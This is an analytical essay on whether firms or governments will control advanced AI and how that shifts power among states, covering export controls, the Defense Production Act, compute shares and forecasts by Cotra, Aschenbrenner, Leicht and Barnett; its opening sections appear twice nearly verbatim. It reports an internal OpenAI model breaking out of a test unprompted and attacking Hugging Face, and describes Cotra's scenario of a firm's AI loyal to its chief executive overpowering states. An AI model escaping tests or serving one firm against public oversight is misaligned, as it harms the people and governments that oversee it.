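# Who controls the development of advanced AI, and what that does to the balance of power among states

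## What it means to control AI development, and how states measure power

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) development is the power to decide whether anyone builds the most capable AI systems, who builds them and for what purpose, and who may use them. The balance of power is the distribution of capabilities among states, together with their tendency to act against any state that grows too strong. A handful of firms now build the most capable AI systems, while governments treat the systems as a source of wealth and military strength. The ranking of states may therefore depend on whether control stays with firms, passes to one government or spreads over several.

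*Advanced AI* means systems at or beyond the most capable level of their time. It includes two kinds of system that people mostly discuss as future ones: *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and *superintelligence*, which would be far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, and some disagreements about when it will arrive are really about the definition. An *intelligence explosion* would be a rapid rise in capability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), Adam Segal reports that many leaders of the main laboratories think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if larger models and more computing power keep bringing gains. He adds that other researchers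 doubt it.

A *frontier developer* is a firm or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. Training requires *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, and produces *model weights*, the numbers that a model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download.

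### Five kinds of control

A government or firm can "control" AI in at least five ways: by owning the developer, setting the developer's goals, holding a veto over training or release, deciding who gets access to the finished model, or controlling the inputs to development. One actor seldom has all five kinds of control, and people who argue about who is in charge often mean different kinds.

Ownership is the most familiar form of control. An owner appoints the managers, pays for the work and keeps the profit. Google, for example, owns both Google DeepMind and an enormous stock of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates, among other things, who has the world's AI chips. A government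 that bought Anthropic would therefore get its staff and model weights but would still need other companies' data centres.

A government can also command the goals of a developer it does not own. In Segal's account of China, the Chinese Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the party also speeds technologies with both civilian and military uses to the armed forces. Segal has little doubt that the party is in command, though he concedes that the interests of firms and the state do not always overlap. He gives no case in which the party made a Chinese firm act against its wishes, which would be the real test of command.

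A veto is a narrower form of control, the power to forbid a training run before it starts or a release after training ends. The closest recent American example is a private letter about Claude Fable 5 that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent to Anthropic in June 2026, days after the model's release. The letter restricted access by people abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States, as the former White House official Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic had released the model on a Tuesday and took it offline for everyone by Friday. The letter was formally a rule about foreign users, and parts of it were still unpublished when McGuire spoke, but its effect was to stop a release. It did not affect training, because Anthropic had already trained the model and kept the weights.

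Control of access usually starts with how the developer chooses to release a model. If customers use it through an API, they send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, so the developer can refuse a customer, forbid a use or switch the service off. If the developer publishes the weights, it permanently gives up most of that power. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available through an API, and finds that open weights without restrictions were the next most common form of release. If a developer denies a state access to one model, the state may therefore be able to download another, possibly weaker one.

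The inputs to AI development are chips, energy, skilled people and money. Whoever controls them can hold back a developer in another country, even without legal authority over it. On 16 November 2026 the same American bureau issued a rule on rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a common yardstick. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that this remote access provides roughly a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models. These estimates are uncertain. In April the same newsletter put remote access at more than a third of the total, but it revised the figure after building a new model of Chinese compute. It also doubts whether the Commerce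 Department will enforce the rule.

Whoever owns or commands a developer can direct its work, whereas vetoes, access restrictions and chip bans can only stop things. This affects the balance of power because a government with only stopping powers can slow a rival or restrain its own firms but still be unable to get the system it wants built. The kinds of control also interact. ChinaTalk reports that a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, apparently helped prompt the letter about Claude Fable 5. Amazon is one of the two main suppliers of Anthropic's compute. If the report is right, a firm that controlled an input helped prompt a government to restrict access to a product that neither of them owned.

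### Who holds the inputs

The most widely quoted compute figures come from Epoch AI, which found that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which most AI runs.) Epoch AI has newer figures in *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes estimates from October 2026 that draw on customs records, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which sorts chips by the company that owns them. The "hyperscalers" in the table are the American companies with the largest fleets of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The investment figures are Stanford's, as Quartz reported them.

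| Input | United States | China | Leading firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by the country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | no count by firm | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% | Google about 25%; five hyperscalers together 71% | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 | Stanford HAI |
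| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | outside the dataset | no count by firm | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | no count by firm | Quartz |

The older figure of 15 percent and the first row's 10 percent can't show whether China's share fell, because one estimate adds up the performance of known clusters and the other traces chips through customs and domestic production. Changes within the newer series are a better guide. The American share of newly acquired compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 percent by number, well above its share by performance, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. It wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington,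 so I would treat both figures with a little caution.

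## What it means to control AI development, and how states measure power

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) development is the power to decide whether anyone builds the most capable AI systems, who builds them and for what purpose, and who may use them. The balance of power is the distribution of capabilities among states, and their tendency to act against any state that grows too strong. A handful of firms now build the most capable AI systems, and governments treat these systems as a source of wealth and military strength. The ranking of states may therefore depend on whether control stays with firms, passes to one government or spreads among several.

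*Advanced AI* means systems at or beyond the most capable level of their time. The term also covers two kinds of system that are mostly discussed as future ones. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and *superintelligence* would be far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Definitions of AGI vary widely, which explains some of the disagreement about when it will arrive. An *intelligence explosion* would be a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many leaders of the main laboratories expect larger models and more computing power to keep producing gains. If they do, he writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers are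 more sceptical.

A *frontier developer* is a firm or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. Training requires *compute* (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) and produces *model weights*, the numbers that a model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download.

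### Five kinds of control

A government or firm can "control" AI in at least five ways. It can own the developer, set the developer's goals, veto training or release, decide who gets access to the finished model, or control the inputs to development. One actor seldom has all five kinds of control, and people who argue about who is in charge often mean different kinds.

Ownership is the most familiar form of control. An owner appoints the managers, pays for the work and keeps the profit. Google DeepMind is a clear example, since Google owns both the laboratory and an enormous stock of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute whose work includes estimating who has the world's AI chips. A government that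 bought Anthropic today would therefore get the staff and the model weights but would still need other companies' data centres.

A government can also set the goals of a developer it does not own, which is how Segal sees China. In his account, the Chinese Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the party also speeds the transfer of technologies with both civilian and military uses to the armed forces. Segal has little doubt that the party is in command, though he concedes that the interests of firms and the state do not always overlap. He gives no case in which the party made a Chinese firm act against its wishes, which would be the real test of command.

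A veto is the narrower power to forbid a training run before it starts or a release after training ends. The closest recent American example came in June 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, sent Anthropic a private letter about its new model, Claude Fable 5. The letter restricted access by people abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States, as the former White House official Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Some of its details were still not public when he spoke. The model had been released on a Tuesday, and by Friday it was offline altogether. The letter was formally a rule about foreign users, but in practice it stopped a release, though it came too late to affect the model's training.

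Control of access usually starts with the developer's choice of how to release a model. Customers who use a model through an API send requests to it over a connection while it stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, so the developer can refuse a customer, forbid a use or switch the service off. A developer that publishes the model's weights permanently gives up most of that power. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available through an API. Unrestricted open weights were the next most common form of release. A state that loses access to one model may therefore be able to download another, possibly weaker one.

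The inputs to AI development are chips, energy, skilled people and money. Whoever controls them can hold back a developer in another country without owning it or having authority over it. On 16 November 2026 the same American bureau issued a rule on rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a standard unit of comparison. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access provides roughly a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models. These estimates are uncertain. In April ChinaTalk had put remote access at more than a third of China's total compute, but it lowered the figure after building a new model of Chinese compute. ChinaTalk also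 doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

Ownership and command let their holder direct what a developer builds, while a veto, a restriction on access or a ban on chips can only stop things. This matters for the balance of power because a government with only the second kind of power can slow a rival or restrain its own firms but may still be unable to get the system it wants. The kinds of control also interact. ChinaTalk reports that a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, apparently helped set off the letter about Claude Fable 5, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Amazon as one of the two main suppliers of Anthropic's compute. If the report is right, a firm that controlled an input helped prompt a government to restrict access to another firm's product.

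### Who holds the inputs

The most widely quoted figures for compute come from Epoch AI, which found that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI.) Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer estimates, from October 2026, based on customs records, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by the company that owns them. The "hyperscalers" in the table are the American companies with the largest fleets of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The investment figures come from Stanford, as reported by Quartz.

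| Input | United States | China | Leading firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by the country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | no count by firm | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% | Google about 25%; five hyperscalers together 71% | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 | Stanford HAI |
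| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | outside the dataset | no count by firm | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | no count by firm | Quartz |

China's 10 percent share in the first row can't be compared directly with the older figure of 15 percent, because one estimate adds up the performance of known clusters and the other traces chips through customs and domestic production. The newer series itself gives a better sign of change. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share by performance, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. Both figures call for some caution, since the report wrongly describes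 Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington.

Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between China's 10 percent share by location and its 5 percent share by ownership. The ownership count leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of a single H100.) The world total was then about 17.1 million, so adding the median raises China's share by ownership to roughly 9 percent, close to the customs figure of 10 percent.

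Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each laboratory used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to a little over a third of the world's total. The margins are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), and Epoch AI concludes only that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories. The rest includes compute for advertising and recommendation systems and for the hyperscalers' cloud customers. A government that wanted to expand a national project quickly would thus probably find most of the chips outside the frontier laboratories.

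The model counts are rougher because Epoch AI's staff choose which models are notable, and a model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. Stanford HAI's web version of the chapter now gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models, perhaps because Epoch AI keeps adding to its database, but the ratio between the two countries is almost the same. Firms alone made 87 of the 95 models and universities alone made one, which is better evidence of who controls development than the national counts are.

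Stanford's data on AI talent leave out China, a large omission because China, according to Segal, trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers. He says the United States still attracts the most talented. But Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone.

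The investment row understates China as well, because it omits the guidance funds through which the Chinese state invests public money. American AI investment is overwhelmingly private. According to Segal, federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, while private investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. Stargate, a joint venture launched in 2025 by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029, according to Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026).

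Energy is the hardest input to divide by country. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about what New York state draws at its peak. It also counts 5,427 data centres of every kind in the United States and 449 in China, but these counts don't account for size.

Some of the scarcest inputs to AI come from outside the United States and China. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes virtually every leading AI chip. Two of the three leading makers of the fast memory those chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Writers on this subject call South Korea a *middle power*, a state other than the United States or China that has real AI assets.

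### Power in a system without a government

Political scientists usually measure power as a stock of resources, because influence is hard to observe. One long-standing but dated index, from the Correlates of War project, combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Shares of compute may be a better guide to the coming decades, or may become just as outdated. Either way, they measure a state's resources rather than what it can do with them.

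Most writers on AI and world politics borrow from Kenneth Waltz's theory, often without naming it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz began from *anarchy*, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. Each state must therefore look after itself. Since all states face the same basic tasks, they differ in how well they can perform them, and the important fact about any period is how those capabilities are distributed. *Polarity* is the number of states strong enough to shape the system, whether one, two or several.

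Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", which is a fair description of models and compute, though the two poles are unequal. Waltz would have required more before calling a state a pole. He ranked states on all their capabilities together, including population, territory, resources, economic and military strength, and political competence, and he denied that these could be weighed separately. On his view, a lead in AI changes polarity only to the extent that it strengthens a state's other capabilities.

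Waltz derived *balancing* from anarchy. When one state grows much stronger, the others have reason to fear it, whatever it intends, because nothing stops it from using its strength later. They respond by building up their own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). States that want only to survive will tend to produce a balance even if no government wants one, and those that fall behind will copy what works for the leaders. The theory is limited, since Waltz did not claim to know when a balance would form or what a particular government would do about a particular rival.

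Balancing also takes time, so the theory might work less well if AI lets one state pull ahead before its rivals can respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is large enough to let its holder dominate the world. RAND, an American research organisation, uses *decisive economic advantage* for a self-reinforcing economic lead that grows until a rival can no longer restore the balance.

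Fear can also drive states that want only safety. John Herz named this the *security dilemma* in 1950: a step that one state takes to protect itself makes others less safe, so they respond in kind, and the first state ends up no safer than before. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis concluded that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to make such preparations hard to tell apart. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the example of image recognition, since the same kind that tags holiday photographs also sorts video from military drones. An outsider who sees a new data centre cannot easily tell which kind of work it will do.

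American controls on chip exports to China may be an example of a security dilemma. They protect an American lead, but they also give China a reason to build a chip industry that American rules cannot reach. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within the past year as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, after tighter controls brought a pause in Nvidia's official exports. This sequence fits a security dilemma but does not prove one, since China had commercial reasons to back Huawei anyway. In the extreme, the same logic can lead a state to *preventive action*, meaning sabotage, attack or coercion intended to stop a rival before it grows stronger.

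### Inventing a technology and benefiting from it

Waltz's theory takes capabilities as given. Research on *diffusion* examines where they come from by studying how a technology spreads to other states and through a state's own economy and armed forces. Its premise is that the inventor often does not gain the most. In Horowitz's example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, as the world's best operator of battleships, saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for those ships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare.

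The state that invents a technology may not be the one that benefits most from it, because inventing and benefiting require different things. A few very good laboratories with enough money can invent a technology, but to benefit from it, thousands of firms, offices and military units have to retrain people, drop habits that used to work and buy whatever else the technology needs. Organisations that are already winning have the least reason to make these changes. Inventions also spread to other states. Horowitz expects applications that grow out of commercial AI to reach many armed forces quickly. He expects those that come from purely military research, or need more compute than most states can afford, to favour whoever is already ahead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding extends the argument about adoption to whole economies.

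Nearly everything in the table above measures the capacity to invent AI, and no row measures how many hospitals, factories or brigades use it well. Segal reports that middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. But he doubts they can keep up if advanced AI starts to improve itself and continues to need huge amounts of energy, compute and capital.

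### Why states want different kinds of control

The remaining body of theory concerns *national objectives*, meaning what a government wants from AI, whether security, wealth, independence, status or the survival of its own regime. Waltz assumed only one objective, survival, and explained states' behavior by the pressure the international system puts on them. Others think this leaves out most of what matters. Andrew Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), argued that states want different things because different groups at home capture or influence them, and that these wants come before any calculation about power.

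Suppose two governments each have one equally good frontier developer at home. One government fears its own citizens, so it will want to control the developer's goals and who may ask the model what, and may accept slower progress in exchange. The other mainly wants growth, so it can leave ownership to investors and product choices to managers, and concentrate on power stations and chip supply. A government with no developer at home may want independence most, and would then pay extra for a weaker model that no foreign company can switch off. Segal calls this goal AI sovereignty and suspects that it is unrealistic for many states.

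Waltz's theory implies that such differences should fade as competition intensifies, leaving governments seeking much the same kind of control, while Moravcsik's implies that they should persist even between close rivals. The stated aims and conduct of particular governments are evidence of which is right, as is the behaviour of firms, which Segal counts as geopolitical actors in their own right.

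The subject therefore combines two questions that specialists often treat separately. The first is who will control advanced AI, and in which of the five senses. The second is how that control will affect the relative power of states, given that rivals will be watching and the holder may not be good at using what it controls.

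## Two accounts of who will hold control: firms and governments

Most forecasts about who will control advanced AI fall into two groups. Some writers expect the firms that build it to keep control, because they already have nearly everything the work requires. Others expect governments to take over once officials see AI as a matter of national security, much as they took over nuclear weapons. The two groups disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and how early governments will act.

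### Why firms might keep control

Frontier developers hold the weights of their models, employ the people who know how to train them, and raise money on a scale few governments match. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Regulators understand the technology less well than the firms do, so a breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. Segal adds that a firm could cut a weaker state off from models or compute during a dispute over taxes or content rules.

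Ajeya Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) takes this reasoning much further. She argues that AI can already find a huge range of security holes in important software, so developers need AI to find and patch them in time. She expects the same dependence to spread to fraud, propaganda and drones, and eventually to armies, which would each need AI to protect them from other armies' AI. This dependence is easier to accept while several firms offer roughly equal systems, as they do now. By her account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

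That could change once AI systems match human researchers at AI research, because the same lead in time would become a much larger lead in capability. If the leading firm is three months ahead and automated research makes progress ten times as fast, its lead is worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leader would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. If neither human institutions nor rival systems could defend against that AI, people would have to rely on the AI itself to protect them from it.

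The firm could then sell its best system or keep it. If it sold the system, the police and the armed forces would depend entirely on one supplier, and if the AI were trained to be loyal to the firm's chief executive, the government would be like one staffed by double agents. Cotra finds it plausible that, if the firm kept the system, a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could quickly develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

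Cotra acknowledges that much of this depends on how fast AI improves. If improvement is slow, rivals catch up and the government has time to act. I think the argument also neglects who owns the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so either firm would have to outgrow the state while using other companies' data centres, which a government could order shut. Google would be harder to stop this way.

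Her remedies also assume a government that can still enforce its rules. She would require firms to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check both. She is less keen on trying to keep several firms evenly matched, because closer competition leaves less time for safety work and nobody could control the balance precisely.

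The political analyst Ian Bremmer raised a similar worry without assuming superintelligence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), he argued that a handful of very large technology companies had gained enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. In a passage that Segal quotes, he says they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, where regulators cannot reach them.

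Bremmer's best example in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. By his account, SpaceX kept Ukraine online within days of the Russian invasion in 2022. Months later, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk had real power over a war, and it came entirely from his control of access to Starlink. But Bremmer does not describe the American government ordering Musk to provide the coverage, which is different from trying to persuade him.

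By 2025 Bremmer had modified his view. Governments had pushed back with export bans and industrial policy, and firms close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, were doing better than those that depended on open world markets. Some technology leaders had also gone into government. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election, then received sweeping authority over the federal government while still running his companies. Bremmer now worries most that state and corporate power will fuse. If they do, it may be impossible to say clearly which of them controls AI in the United States.

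Governments could also lose control without any firm trying to take it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He imagines an international ban on training runs above a compute threshold, with large clusters of chips gathered into monitored data centres. Such a ban would work only if dangerous models need large clusters and governments know where those clusters are.

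Both conditions could fail. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or in just over one year at the fastest. Meanwhile, smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a few chips may be enough to run it, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

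Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, though he expects them to lobby hard against restraint and perhaps use their own models to sway the public. He rates algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. His argument therefore supports the claim that governments may lose control more than the claim that today's firms will hold it. If a small cluster becomes enough to train a dangerous model, neither governments nor OpenAI will be able to stop other people from training one.

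### Why governments might take control

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

He expected the government to move late and then very quickly, as it did with Covid in early 2020. Successive jumps in capability would persuade more officials, and eventually a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories would lead the government to act. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941.

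Aschenbrenner thought the project could go ahead without literal nationalisation. The government might form a joint venture with the laboratories and the cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

He gives three main reasons why the government would insist. A private company probably cannot keep out Chinese intelligence without help that only a state can give. Officials will not leave what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon under the sole command of a chief executive. Competing firms may be unable to slow down together when a safety problem needs time to solve.

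His deadline has not passed, and at least one event resembles the demonstration he had in mind. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test without instructions and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The American government has so far responded to the growing risks with negotiations, informal pressure and temporary restrictions, well short of a merged national laboratory.

A reply, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, objects to the comparison with the atomic bomb, arguing that the bomb is unlike most military technologies. It also examines which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software built around a model is a poor candidate, because a few engineers can write it in months. If the hard step is making chips, export controls might achieve much of what Washington wants without a government project.

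In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht gives a more general reason to expect state control. Modern states established themselves by disarming rivals within their borders, and they kept their monopoly on force by absorbing later technologies such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers. They sometimes failed, as when the American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the "Crypto Wars" but the technology was too easy to spread. Leicht thinks AI will be easier to control than encryption because it depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. The government also needs the firms, for its strategic lead and for the stock market, so he expects the firms to accept a great deal of control in exchange for being able to keep competing.

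He adds that control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to watch for other developers, monitor chips and widen its own lead. Leicht and Barnett both start from the fact that AI hardware is concentrated today, but Barnett expects this advantage to erode unless governments act soon. Both could be right, because a government might achieve the lockdown Leicht describes if it acts early but might lose the chance if it waits.

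Leicht did not treat this outcome as certain in an earlier essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He noted there that Aschenbrenner had treated nationalisation as inevitable and that leaders of AI firms often made similar predictions. As the essay's title suggests, such forecasts might help cause what they predict.

Governments may also gain control gradually. Leicht describes an early stage in which officials, without any new law, tell developers they would like to be involved in decisions that affect security. The developers agree, partly because they fear what the government might otherwise do and partly because their own products alarm them. A forum post from March 2025, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, had outlined a similar scenario, in which a few officials visit each laboratory to follow its progress unofficially. The post also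 claims that existing law is enough for a full government takeover, but the author is not a lawyer and took the list of relevant laws from a chatbot.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun, since it usually starts with subsidies, equity stakes, procurement, export controls and vetoes. His examples include the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, reports that India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support, and Europe's publicly backed "AI factories". The trend is real, but his definition of nationalisation is broad enough to include subsidies that may give a government no say over what a firm builds and vetoes that may give it no share of the profits.

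### What each lever can do in law

The American government has jurisdiction over the most important firms, so the limits of American law matter a great deal to this dispute. Export controls are the tool it has used most. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, an online journal of national security law, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

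In June 2026 Commerce applied this method to models. Its letter to Anthropic relied on a section of the Act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce can issue such a letter quickly because few people have to approve it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

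It is unclear whether the law allows this. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter targeted the models themselves without identifying any controlled output, and that Commerce's own export bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the entry that would have covered model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if Commerce can regulate remote access to a model, it could also regulate many other cloud products. Because the order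 has ended, the courts may never settle the question.

Controls on chips have a firmer legal basis, and most of the argument is about whether they are wise. Sam Winter-Levy explains in *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024) that supporters want to preserve a lead and keep the means of building advanced AI among close allies. Opponents reply that American firms would lose customers and foreign rivals would grow, as may have happened when the United States restricted exports of commercial satellites.

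The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the government stronger powers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they differ. Title VII lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it in an order, since rescinded, that made AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, which it does regularly. Title I also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, though the government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

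Much depends on whether the government wants a product the firm already makes. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act because Anthropic would not drop its contractual bans on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that Claude without those bans is the same product, while Anthropic could argue that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

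An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and by default the regulations let companies refuse orders for products they do not supply. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws, and Anthropic could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech. A firm that ignored the order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and immediately challenge the order in court. But the threat may be enough to change a firm's behaviour, however a court might eventually rule.

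The Act also has political limits. It expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Morgan Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Trump says the Act and other existing laws are enough to deal with AI threats, while experts warn that nobody has tested such tools on frontier models. Two Democratic senators objected to Hegseth's threat (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*). Colin Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October 2026, for example, Trump invoked it to finance oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

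Compute allocation may be the most powerful use of the Act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could claim so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalisation, without the government owning any AI firms. Allocation would also cover the many chips that frontier laboratories do not use. But the cloud companies and their customers would have strong reasons to sue, and courts have rarely ruled on how far the allocation power extends.

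The government doesn't need emergency powers to influence firms through procurement, since it can set terms for what it buys. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". A firm that refuses can lose the business, and the Pentagon can also designate it a supply chain risk, as it did with Anthropic. According to Lawfare, that designation came with a six-month transition during which Anthropic would keep serving the military. The company promised to challenge any such designation in court. Procurement terms have more influence on firms that need government customers than on firms with plenty of private ones.

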